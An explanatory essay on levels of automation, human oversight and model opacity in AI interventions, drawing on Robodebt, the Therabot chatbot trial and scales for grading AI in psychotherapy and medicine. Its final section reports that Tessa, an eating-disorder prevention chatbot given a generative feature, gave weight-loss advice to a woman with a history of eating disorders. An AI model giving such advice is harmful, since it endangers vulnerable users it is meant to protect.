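# Levels of automation in AI-based interventions, and the opaque probabilistic models beneath them

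## What is automated, and what makes a model opaque

An AI-based intervention is a treatment, test, service or piece of advice that an AI system delivers or helps a person deliver. In emergency departments, for example, patients arrive faster than doctors can see them, so a nurse sorts them by urgency, a process called triage. Software can help by estimating each patient's risk and proposing an order. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, lists this use among its examples from public services. It defines an AI system as a computational system that uses statistics or other mathematics to do work that would otherwise require human intelligence, and that "either assists or replaces the judgment" of the people who decide.

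The triage software could show the nurse a number and leave everything else to her, or it could send a patient to the waiting room with nobody watching. These uses are far apart in what engineers call the level of automation, which is how much of a task, and of the authority to decide and act, people give to the machine. We can't tell from the level of automation whether anyone can see how the software arrived at its number. The software might use a short formula or a neural network, a model that passes numbers through many layers of simple calculations. Even the developers of a neural network may be unable to follow how it gets from input to output.

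Anyone judging such a system needs to know what the machine does, what the human does, what kind of model the system uses, and who is responsible for errors. Engineers have worked on how to divide tasks between machines and humans since the 1970s.

### Ten levels and four functions

The idea of grading automation by level comes from undersea work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how a person can control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. Divers were reaching their depth limits, and no robot of the time could manage an unfamiliar job alone, so the question was how to divide the work between an operator and a computer. Sheridan and Verplank arranged the possible divisions on a ten-level scale.

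*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reprints the scale in a later wording. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance, and the human makes every decision and takes every action. At level 5 the computer carries out the one action it has suggested if the human approves. At level 10 it decides everything and acts on its own, ignoring the human. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the 1978 original differed at its lowest levels, where the human did the whole job until the computer carried out the decision. This makes sense for a workplace that people could not reach.

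At levels 7 to 9, the computer has already acted, and the levels differ only in whether it must inform the human afterwards, does so if asked, or decides for itself whether to. The scale therefore measures both who makes the decision and whether the human is told about it.

A single number also doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In the triage example, monitors may send pulse and blood pressure to the patient's record automatically, and the software may calculate the risk by itself. The decision stays at level 4, because the software only suggests who should go first, and the action stays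 at level 1, because the nurse fetches the patient. Calling this "a level 4 system" would describe only one of the four functions. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. The nurse who used to assess patients now spends part of her shift checking the software's assessments.

Researchers still apply the ten levels to AI. Ziadeh and Knoche describe software that completes an action the user has already chosen, at level 10, and then suggests what the result might mean, at level 4. Many of the systems in their survey were cruder, automating the entire analysis and leaving the user only to accept or reject a recommendation. None of the studies behind these systems had asked users which parts they wanted help with. The level also doesn't predict how people behave. Some studies of level 4 systems found that experts showed automation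 bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, and others did not.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) goes further and rejects the single scale, on which more automation always means less human control. It puts automation and human control on separate axes and urges designers to aim high on both. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, describes how some aerospace manufacturers chose "hard" automation, in which the flight system can override the pilot to prevent human error, while others chose "soft" automation, which the pilot can override. This supports separating the two axes, because two aircraft may automate the same manoeuvre but differ in whether the pilot can override the system. The objection to the single scale seems right, but it is less clear whether designers can have high automation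 and high control in every setting, since people can only control what they have time to look at.

### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents more often describe the human's role in terms of a loop, the repeated cycle in which a system takes in data, produces an output and acts on it. A human in the loop takes part in every decision. A human on the loop monitors the system's overall operation and can step in. When humans are out of the loop, the system runs without anyone taking part or watching. This can be a reasonable choice. Laux notes that designers commonly consider when a system works better without people, and that aircraft manufacturers have steadily reduced manual flying to improve safety.

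Human choices affect a system's decisions even when it runs without human involvement. For example, before card-payment software can refuse payments, someone has to choose the score at which it will do so, and that choice affects every refusal. This may be the developer (the organisation that builds the system) or the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

The loop vocabulary is vague about when a human can intervene, and that timing can matter greatly to a patient. Laux therefore distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A "first-degree" overseer can change an output before it takes effect, as when a doctor rejects a proposed diagnosis and spares the patient the wrong treatment. A "second-degree" overseer reviews the output afterwards, for example by checking the system's logs, and can only correct or reverse what has already happened.

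Under prior approval, the strict form of oversight before the event, a person must accept each output before it takes effect. Under later review, a person checks all or a sample of the outputs after they have taken effect. Level 6 of the ten-level scale lies between the two: the computer gives a person a limited time to veto an output, then goes ahead if there is no veto. An output can therefore take effect while the overseer is away, whereas prior approval would hold it until someone accepted it.

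The choice between them should depend largely on whether anyone can undo an error. For example, a website can restore a post it wrongly removed, but a nurse cannot take back an injection. But prior approval takes a person's time in every case, and it can become a formality. Laux reports that legal scholars worry a nominal human will rubber-stamp what the system produces. Laux also cites research in which people both over-rely and under-rely on algorithmic advice, but notes that scholars still dispute that evidence.

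### Three reasons why a model is opaque

An overseer with the time and authority to reject an output may still be unable to tell whether she should. A model is opaque when its users, and often its makers, cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: trade secrecy, the user's lack of training, and the model's complexity. These need different remedies, and disclosure fully resolves only secrecy.

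A developer that sells triage software may keep the formula, code or training data secret to protect its business. This secrecy ends if a law, contract or court order makes the developer publish them.

Publication does much less for a nurse who has never studied statistics. Even a complete technical description may not help her without training or a colleague who can explain it. Developers have tried a simpler form of disclosure, the model card, which is a short document on a model's training data, known biases and intended use. Some of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche gathered found that model cards increased users' trust and reduced automation bias, while others found no effect. Adding explanations can also fail because users do not understand them or are overwhelmed by them.

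Disclosure does little to reduce opacity that comes from complexity. If a developer published the millions of numbers inside a large neural network, a reader could in principle redo the whole calculation by hand, get the same risk estimate, and still not know why a particular patient scored high. The developer wouldn't know either. Publication does let outsiders test the model and measure how often it fails and for whom, but these tests don't explain individual outputs.

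Steimers and Schneider (2022), writing about safety at work in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, see an advantage in models simple enough for people to interpret. People can check and maintain such a model, and can remove by hand any input that has no causal link to the result. Steimers and Schneider add that simpler models are often less likely to give a correct result. A hospital may thus have to choose between a model that its staff can check and one that is right more often.

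Even the better model will be wrong some of the time because it is probabilistic, meaning that it computes probabilities learned from data. A classifier, which sorts cases into groups, learns from examples that people have labelled, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam", and typically gives each new case a score. If the scores are accurate as probabilities, then of 100 patients with a score of 0.8 for some illness, about 80 have it and about 20 do not, even though the model is working properly. Steimers and Schneider point out that a case far from the boundary between two groups is a safer prediction only if the training data included plenty of similar cases, so for an unusual patient that distance is no guide to how safe the prediction is. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind today's chatbots, produces text by repeatedly estimating which word fragment is likely to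 come next. It estimates how likely the wording is, not whether the statement is true, so a fluent sentence can be false. Because the process is probabilistic, the same question can also get different answers on different occasions.

### Automation against opacity

An intervention's level of automation and its model's opacity can vary independently, so a grid can show them on separate axes. Opacity here refers only to the model's complexity. It excludes secrecy and people's lack of technical training, because both can change while the model stays the same.

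| | People can follow the model | People cannot follow the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Low automation: a person decides** | A calculator applies a published formula for kidney function to a blood result, and a doctor sets the dose | A neural network marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, and a radiologist makes the diagnosis |
| **High automation: the system acts** | Robodebt divides a yearly income by 26 and raises a debt | A neural network removes posts from a social network |

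The doctor with the calculator can check both the result and how it was calculated. The radiologist cannot check how the model reached its result, but she can look at the X-ray herself, and she needs that second source of evidence to oversee the model safely. When a network removes posts without human review, the people who run it can neither trace its reasoning nor look at every case, so they must rely on appeals and on counting errors over many cases. Real services combine these arrangements. At Meta, according to Laux, the removal of posts that break the rules appears to be largely automated, while a smaller number go to human moderators.

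Automating a decision heavily is not necessarily safe, even when the model is readable. One example is Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the Department of Human Services divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to estimate what they had earned each fortnight. If the estimate differed from what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

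Averaging a year's income across fortnights is accurate only for someone whose income stays the same all year, which is unlikely for people who move on and off benefits. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and spends the other half out of work and on benefits. Her yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported no income for the thirteen fortnights without work, but the formula assigns her A$1,000 in each of them, so she appears to have received benefits she wasn't entitled to.

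Automation made this faulty calculation a national problem. By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a law society's journal. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports a total of A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. Information Age gives a higher figure of 526,000 people receiving debt notices. Some recipients took out loans, used credit cards or ran down their retirement savings to pay.

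Robodebt's formula was simple enough to understand, which helped critics show exactly where it went wrong but gave no one the power to stop the letters. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against government decisions, struck down the use of income averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme ran until 2019, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted her verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

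Robodebt sat at about level 7 on the ten-level scale, where the computer acts and then informs the human. But the human it informed was the supposed debtor, who then had to do the checking. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that some of these people could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The underlying model was a rule-based system, software that follows steps people wrote in advance. It had no learned probabilities, and only a broad definition of AI would include it.

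The state paid for the error. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme counted a class action settlement and the cancellation of debts based on averaging among the scheme's costs. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) lists the commission's recommendations, which include stronger accountability among senior public servants and more review and oversight of automated decisions.

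## Scales that grade AI in psychotherapy and medicine

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe one operator and one machine, but psychotherapy involves a patient and a therapist even without software. Now that large language models can converse with patients, researchers have proposed new scales for mental health care and for medicine generally. These scales grade different things, so the same system can score low on one and high on another. Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States built and tested, is a good test case because it wrote its own replies to patients while staff monitored them.

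### The Therabot trial

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, used a national advertising campaign on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They grouped the participants by condition and randomly assigned them to use the chatbot, Therabot, or join a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 104 people were on the waiting list, which leaves 106 with Therabot. The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that the Therabot group received daily prompts to use it during a four-week treatment phase and could continue using it afterwards without prompts.

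The developers had fine-tuned an LLM (trained it further) on therapy dialogues that experts had selected. Its approach came from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy that works on a patient's thoughts and habits. Each time a user wrote something, the software sent the model the message, a prompt and the conversation history, according to the National Elf Service. The model then composed an answer, and nobody approved it before the patient saw it. Trained staff checked every reply after it was sent and contacted the participant to correct any that were inappropriate. Emergency safeguards included an on-screen crisis button and, as Crisis Now reports, a member of the care team who could call or text the user.

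On average, participants exchanged 260 messages with Therabot and used it for a little over six hours. Staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct something the chatbot had written. The 106 users exchanged roughly 27,000 messages in total, so staff intervened about once per thousand messages. That rate is low, but staff had to read every message to find the 28 that needed intervention.

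Symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average among Therabot users, anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These percentages measure change among users, not the difference from the waiting list, where some people may also have improved. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot did better than the waiting list, but people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of daily reminders and a chatbot that replies. Staff also oversaw the chatbot during the trial, and the researchers caution that generative systems can become dangerous to users in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

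Dartmouth both developed and deployed Therabot, so the same team was responsible for correcting faulty replies. A clinic that bought such a chatbot would have to agree with the developer on who reads the messages and who is responsible for any faulty replies they miss.

### Supervision, and the comparison with cars

The most direct way to grade an AI psychotherapy system is by how closely a therapist supervises it. Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024) describe three stages in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* and compare each to a level of car automation. At the assistive stage, the AI helps briefly with a small part of the job, like automatic emergency braking. At the collaborative stage, it does much of the work while a human watches and overrides it when necessary, like adaptive cruise control. At the fully autonomous stage, it works without direct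 human oversight, like a self-driving car.

The running example is CBT for insomnia. An assistive LLM chats with the patient to collect last week's sleep diary, so the therapist can get through an ordinary session faster. A collaborative LLM also summarises the diary, drafts an explanation of the treatment, and proposes a sleep schedule. The therapist reviews and adapts all this before discussing it with the patient. A fully autonomous LLM delivers the whole course over several sessions, and no therapist checks the content before the patient receives it.

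Each stage has drawbacks. Supervising an assistive tool is extra work for the therapist. Collaborative systems may save little time if their drafts need heavy correction, and busy therapists may stop checking the drafts, especially if their employer gives them more patients because they have AI. A fully autonomous system could miss a risk of suicide or give harmful care, and Stade and colleagues point out that it would be unclear who was responsible for malpractice. They suggest that assistive and collaborative systems will suit the short and medium term better, and they leave open whether full automation is an appropriate goal.

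Therabot is hard to place on this scale because the Dartmouth trial fits two stages equally well. One is the more advanced form of the collaborative stage, in which a chatbot delivers structured treatment semi-independently while a provider monitors the discussion and takes over when necessary. The other is the fully autonomous stage, in which content goes straight to the patient, as it did in the trial, where staff read replies that patients had already received. The type of therapy also suggests the autonomous stage. Stade and colleagues expect collaborative systems to keep to standardised treatments, and they give acceptance and commitment therapy as an example for the autonomous stage. Therabot drew on "third-wave" CBT, the family of newer therapies to which that treatment belongs.

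The comparison with cars is popular, and Vivek Srikumar, a computer scientist who helped write another of these scales, also uses it. It derives from J3016, a standard in which the Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Agents Are Coming* that driving and therapy are too different for the comparison to hold. A self-driving car may take in a terabyte of sensor data an hour and has to react within milliseconds. A conversation carries far less than a gigabyte an hour, and the hard part is working out what an ambiguous remark means and keeping track of a person over months.

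They also object that, unlike people in a car, patients can't become passengers as automation increases, because therapy works through what patients do. A good system would make them more active. Applied literally, the driving levels could already place internet-based therapy courses with a human available on request at something like level 4, even though most such courses are fairly static programs. Their human support is light, similar to that of the remote operators who help driverless taxis in ambiguous situations.

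The point about data concerns how hard the system is to build and has little to do with who should supervise it. The point about passengers is more damaging, and can be taken further. Someone driving with cruise control is the user, the supervisor and the person who gets hurt in a crash. In therapy, the patient uses the chatbot and suffers the harm, but someone the patient may never meet supervises it. A scale that is clear for cars becomes ambiguous when different people hold these roles.

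### Who writes what the patient reads

*A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy* (Imel, Creed and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into four categories, A to D. *The Therabot Is In*, a teaching column from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the categories more fully. Despite its title, the column is not about the Dartmouth chatbot.

In category A, people write all the material in advance. The patient picks from a list of answers or types freely, and an algorithm selects the prewritten reply that fits best. In category B, the AI evaluates human therapists by summarising their sessions and giving them feedback, sometimes during the session. In category C, the AI assists the therapist, for instance by suggesting that she show more empathy or ask about something the patient just mentioned, and she decides what to say. In category D, the AI writes the therapy and delivers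 it directly to the patient.

The University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?* presents these categories as levels of automation along a continuum. The order from A to D corresponds more closely to how much of what the patient reads or hears comes from a model than to the amount of human supervision: none in A and B, some in C, and all in D. Supervision does not decline from A to D. A scripted chatbot in category A can talk to a patient with no therapist involved, while categories B and C have a therapist in every session. Category D may have no human supervision, or staff may read every message, as in the Therabot trial.

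Therabot clearly belongs in category D, but D is broad. The University of Utah describes D as care "possibly with supervision", while the Association for Psychological Science's column says that human oversight remains. A companion chatbot that someone turns to for comfort would presumably also belong in D, although Heinz and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News, warn that such chatbots are neither trained nor evaluated for treating clinical-level symptoms.

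Category B is unusual among these scales because the AI does no therapy. Imel told the University of Utah that evaluating a psychotherapy session is slow, labour-intensive and unreliable, and rarely happens. An expert would have to listen to a recording of the session and write feedback. A suitably trained LLM can identify the core components of a treatment quickly, often in real time. The Utah researchers are working with SafeUT, the state's text-based crisis line, on tools that evaluate counsellors' sessions to help them maintain their skills and learn new ones. A human counsellor still writes to the person in crisis. If the AI's evaluation is wrong, the counsellor may learn a bad habit or get an unfair rating, but any harm to the person in crisis is indirect.

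Imel has a financial interest in this category. He co-founded Lyssn, a Seattle company that develops AI-based programs to improve the quality of behavioural health services, and the Imel and colleagues paper lists Lyssn among its affiliations. Srikumar, his co-author, asks why anyone would deploy the riskiest version of the technology when lighter ones could already help clinicians. His example is a note-taking application, but the argument also favours Lyssn's products. It is a reasonable argument, but buyers should know who is making it and should ask for evidence from outside the company that the ratings are accurate.

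### Capability

Schuster and colleagues grade how capable a system is. Their scale has five levels:

- **Knowledge (level 1):** the system can answer exam questions and explain a disorder, but it has no therapeutic skills.
- **Elementary (level 2):** it can carry out a single technique within one conversation, such as Socratic questioning, in which the therapist's questions lead a patient to examine a belief.
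- **Integration (level 3):** it stays consistent over several weeks, connects one exercise with another, and forms a basic picture of the patient's case.
- **Saturation (level 4):** it handles most of a standard treatment over months and recognises when it needs a human.
- **Mastery (level 5):** it could treat almost any patient from beginning to end. Schuster and colleagues call this purely hypothetical with current technology.

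One of their examples illustrates what the higher levels require. A patient usually goes running with his partner, Kiara, on Wednesdays and finishes work early on Fridays. A system needs to have stored these facts to suggest that he ask Kiara to join him for a second run on Friday, rather than just recommend more exercise.

Therabot probably belongs at level 2 or 3. It could hold an open-ended conversation, and the model received the conversation history with each new message. But the trial measured patients' symptoms, not whether the chatbot formed a coherent picture of each case. Schuster and colleagues complain that most studies of AI therapy are short and that the systems in them clearly lack the coherence over time needed to come close to a real therapist. They want tests over several sessions to replace the exam-style questions that are still common.

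They also criticise the three stages of Stade and colleagues as coarse and based on a metaphor, which seems fair. Their claim that Stade and colleagues assume a more linear course of development is less fair, because Stade and colleagues wrote that progress through the stages might not be linear, and that structured treatments such as CBT for insomnia could be automated sooner than flexible ones.

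A patient can't tell from a system's capability level whether anyone is supervising it. Levels 3 and 4 include human oversight, but only as something the system needs, and a clinic may provide less. Schuster and colleagues accept that fairly simple systems can operate with considerable autonomy towards patients and may still do some good. They also warn that technical skill doesn't guarantee results, since therapy depends on the patient's motivation and relationship with the therapist. A level 5 system might follow a treatment manual perfectly and still help patients less than a human would.

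Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make a similar separation for AI agents, which take actions such as browsing the web or running code. They argue that the developer decides how much autonomy an agent has, separately from what the agent can do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs all day without supervision.

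### Authority to act

Outside psychotherapy, medical scales mostly grade how much authority to interpret and act a doctor has handed to the AI. The American Medical Association, which maintains the billing codes American doctors use, divides AI services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. An assistive system detects something relevant, for example by marking a spot on a scan. An augmentative system also analyses or measures what it finds. A doctor still has to interpret the results of both. An autonomous system interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor taking part at the time.

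Therabot is closest to autonomous, since no clinician reviewed the model's replies before patients saw them. These classes fit it poorly, though, because they suit tests that end in a finding, which a therapy conversation does not. The meaning of "assistive" also varies between scales. On the scale from Stade and colleagues, an assistive system can interview a patient about her sleep, which goes well beyond marking a spot on a scan. A hospital comparing two products labelled assistive has to find out which scale each seller used.

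*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly of agents for medical imaging, proposes assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous levels. At the lower two, a clinician confirms or reviews the output before anyone acts on it. At the top level, the agent runs a whole clinical workflow and calls a human only for exceptions. According to the survey, no current system fully achieves this. Therabot fits none of these levels. Its replies reached patients without review, which rules out the lower two, but it didn't run the whole workflow, because the researchers screened the participants and staff dealt with emergencies.

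A scale for dentistry avoids this problem by grading each function separately, much as Parasuraman and colleagues did. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, puts the important break at level 3 of a scale from 0 to 5, where a system goes from informing the dentist to acting. For example, a robot may guide the placement of an implant along a path that the dentist has approved, while she watches and can stop it. The right level also depends partly on whether anyone can undo the step, and no dentist can put back bone that a drill has removed. Shujaat says that nobody has validated the scale yet, but grading each function separately also works well for Therabot. It had high autonomy in writing replies, very little in checking them for harm, which staff did, and none in deciding who would receive the treatment.

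Feng and colleagues describe authority in terms of the user's role, and illustrate each role with the same request to the same agent, a report on the economic impact of generative AI. As an *operator*, the user does the research and the agent helps when asked. As a *collaborator*, she splits the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time. As a *consultant*, she leaves the work to the agent but gives it feedback and direction. As an *approver*, she only signs off important steps or helps when the agent is stuck, such as by supplying a password. As an *observer*, she can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch while the agent produces the report by itself.

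On this scale, the user is whoever makes the initial request. In the Therabot trial this was the patient, who could choose the subject and stop whenever she liked. That made her an operator or a collaborator, so Therabot had low autonomy. But a patient with depression is in a poor position to judge whether the therapy is sound. The staff could judge it, but they don't count as users. If they did, they would fall somewhere between approver and observer, closer to observer. They read messages only after the software had sent them, so they couldn't approve them, but they could contact the patient with a correction.

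Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Their proposed test starts with the agent working alone and adds human help until it succeeds often enough. The result would be useful, but it measures how much help the agent needs, which depends on capability, and they designed their scale to exclude capability.

### The type of model

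The table sets the five main scales side by side, with the most plausible place for Therabot on each.

| Scale | What it grades | Therabot's place | Whether it records the type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stade and colleagues | Mainly supervision by a therapist | Between collaborative and fully autonomous | No, it covers only LLMs |
| Imel and colleagues | Mainly who writes and delivers the therapy | D | In part, because A separates scripted replies from generated ones |
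| Schuster and colleagues | Capability | Probably level 2 or 3 of 5 | In part, because it distinguishes single models from systems of several agents |
| American Medical Association | Who interprets the data | Closest to autonomous | No |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's involvement | Level 1 or 2 of 5 for the patient, near 5 for the staff | No |

Therabot would be at about level 7 on the older ten-level scale, the same level as Robodebt, although Therabot ran an LLM and Robodebt did a single division.

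The type of model determines what kind of checking is possible. If people have written every reply in advance, a clinician can read all of them before the first patient logs in. Therabot's replies didn't exist until the model composed them, so staff had to read them as they appeared. A buyer can use Category A to tell whether the wording can be checked in advance, but the category doesn't guarantee that the whole system is readable. When patients type freely, the algorithm that chooses among the prewritten replies could be an opaque model.

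Even specialists get the type of model wrong. Stade and colleagues describe Woebot, a chatbot for depression, as rule-based, with human-written content. *The Digital Mirror* (2026), a review of generative AI in mental health, lists it among the first generative therapy systems. Readers of the review could conclude that generative chatbots have a longer record of success than they do, because some of the evidence comes from scripted ones.

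Woebot's developers later made a version with generative elements. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a two-week trial that compared it with the rule-based version. Of 160 people, 81 used the generative version and 79 the rule-based one, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which. The researchers chose this comparison to isolate the effect of adding generative AI, but a scale that grades only supervision would put both versions at the same level.

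Recording the type of model separately isn't difficult. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion among university students*, a 2026 review, labels each system rule-based, generative or hybrid (scripted modules combined with generated language), and notes in a separate entry how much human support the users had. The reviewers did not claim that one type works better, because researchers had tested the types at different times, in different places and against different comparators.

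### What a simple scale is still good for

A form with separate entries for authorship, supervision, authority, capability and type of model would describe Therabot better than any of these scales, but most people will never fill in or read one. According to the University of Utah, users and even health systems often can't tell whether they are dealing with a scripted chatbot, a coaching tool for therapists or an autonomous AI therapist. Even a single-letter category would help them. Srikumar defends the categories on the grounds that the same questions about risk, consent and responsibility come up at every level, but the consequences of the answers change. A hospital manager who learns that a product is in category D knows to ask who reads the messages, how soon, and what happens at night. A regulator can use the level to decide which products to examine first.

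Patients may need the help most, because many find these tools without a clinician. Schuster and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 people in Ukraine in which 2.8% had used LLMs for psychological support, compared with 3.9% who had consulted a psychologist or psychiatrist. Someone using a general-purpose chatbot for support might notice a label saying that no person checks the replies, but will not study a taxonomy.

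A label becomes misleading when the human supervision it describes changes. Nicholas Jacobson, who worked on the Therabot trial, told Dartmouth that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available provider. A service that tried to reach them would struggle to have staff read every message. If staff stopped reading every message, Therabot would move from the border of the collaborative stage to fully autonomous, even with its code unchanged.

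## Tessa, a scripted chatbot that began to write its own answers

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Researchers wrote its replies in advance and tested it in a randomised trial. The company that ran it later added a feature that composed new answers, but Tessa's name and published evidence stayed the same. In May 2023, Tessa gave weight-loss advice to a woman with a history of eating disorders.

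### From Student Bodies to Tessa

Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online programme that uses CBT to lower the risk of eating disorders. The programme worked better when a human moderator gave feedback and encouragement. But moderators spent over 45 minutes with participants, according to The Hospitalist (2022), which was too much to offer everyone at risk. The researchers therefore adapted the programme for a chatbot that could provide some of the encouragement. X2AI, a private company later renamed Cass, supplied the software platform.

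*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team including Nicholas Jacobson, who later worked on Therabot, built Tessa. Their version, Body Positive, had an introduction and eight conversations in a fixed order, on subjects such as media images, exercise and healthy eating. The team wrote the conversations, and X2AI's platform added a crisis module that reacted to keywords and an algorithm that sorted users' replies into positive, negative and unsure.

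The team found it hard to write replies in advance for people they had never met. One user, asked to name some good things about themselves, wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user, asked to set a small goal for healthy eating, wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa suggested a pat on the back for the hard work.

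Seven reviewers read transcripts every month from December 2019 to May 2020 to find such failures. Tessa received 52,129 comments from 2,409 people, and reading them took the reviewers no more than 60 hours in total. The team replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording and used the sorting algorithm to choose gentler replies for people who answered negatively. The reviewers found only a few minor errors among the 26,305 comments received from 10 March 2020 onwards.

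The randomised trial *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) gave Tessa to 352 women at high risk of an eating disorder, put another 348 on a waiting list, and followed both groups for six months. Concerns about weight and shape fell further in the Tessa group, by 0.20 standard deviations at three months and 0.19 at six, which is conventionally considered a small effect. Overall symptoms of eating disorders also fell further at three months (0.29), but the difference was no longer significant at six. Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or the belief that thin is ideal. At six months, the odds of not having developed an eating disorder were about twice as high in the Tessa group, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.6 times.

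The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a non-profit, helped pay for the study. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist on NEDA's research advisory council, told The Hospitalist that the design was "very preliminary", because a comparison with a waiting list can't show whether Tessa works better than another intervention.

### Three designs behind one chat window

Suppose a woman recovering from anorexia wants to ask a chatbot how to lose weight safely. How the chatbot handles her question depends on which of three designs it uses.

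If a chatbot offers only buttons, a user can't ask questions in her own words. She might press "Healthy eating" and get the text that experts wrote for that button. A clinician can read every path through the program before anyone uses it. The company may keep the paths secret, but they aren't too complex to understand. The program's typical faults are badly written text and missing buttons.

If the user can type freely, a learned classifier may match her message to one of a list of expected topics and select the prewritten text for that topic. Scientific American describes Woebot and another mental health chatbot, Wysa, as choosing prewritten text in this way. The replies are still fixed, but a clinician can't foresee every pairing of message and reply, and may be unable to find out why the classifier chose a particular reply. Tessa's software once treated "No, sorry" as a yes and replied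 "Great!"

Some bad matches come from rules that are easy to read but ignore context, rather than from opacity. When a user wrote that negative talk about their body was only "hurting myself", Tessa asked about suicidal thoughts because that phrase was on the crisis module's list of keywords.

A generative model answers the woman's question with text that nobody wrote beforehand, so the wording becomes opaque as well as the choice of subject. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) points out that such software is harder to audit because its answers have no clear origin. A developer can restrict the material the model draws on, but the model can still combine acceptable facts into advice that is wrong for this woman, such as a calorie limit that is sensible for most adults but could be dangerous for her.

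She can't tell from the screen which design she is using. She can see whether there are buttons, but some chatbots also have a text box, and a typed message looks the same whether it goes to a classifier or a generative model. The chatbot's description of itself may not help either. Kleeman (2023) reports in *Does AI know you better than you know yourself?* that when Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the eating disorder field, opened Tessa in May 2023, it introduced itself as "an AI chatbot", which would fit either kind of model.

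Specialists disagree about which design Tessa originally had. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argue that it was never truly rule-based, because it included X2AI's proprietary sorting algorithm. They cite the reply about "great qualities", which is a poor example because a fixed line of praise caused the mistake and the algorithm was part of the repair. Their conclusion is still right, and Chan and colleagues had already called Tessa a hybrid of a rule-based chatbot and some features of AI. Stade and colleagues classed it as rule-based in 2024. All of them could agree that people had written every reply in Body Positive, which put the original Tessa in Category A.

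### The upgrade and the weight-loss advice

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. The Wall Street Journal reports that NEDA meant it for visitors at risk of an eating disorder, not for people who already seemed to have one. Later that year Cass added a generative component to its chatbots, including Tessa. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, called the change part of a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature", according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

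In March 2023 NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told helpline volunteers that the organisation would close the line and expand its use of Tessa, which she called a "moderated, fully automated resource". The helpline had six paid employees and about 200 volunteers, and it had received nearly 70,000 contacts in the previous year. NEDA later denied that it had meant Tessa to replace the helpline. News of the closure made many people, including Maxwell, curious about the chatbot.

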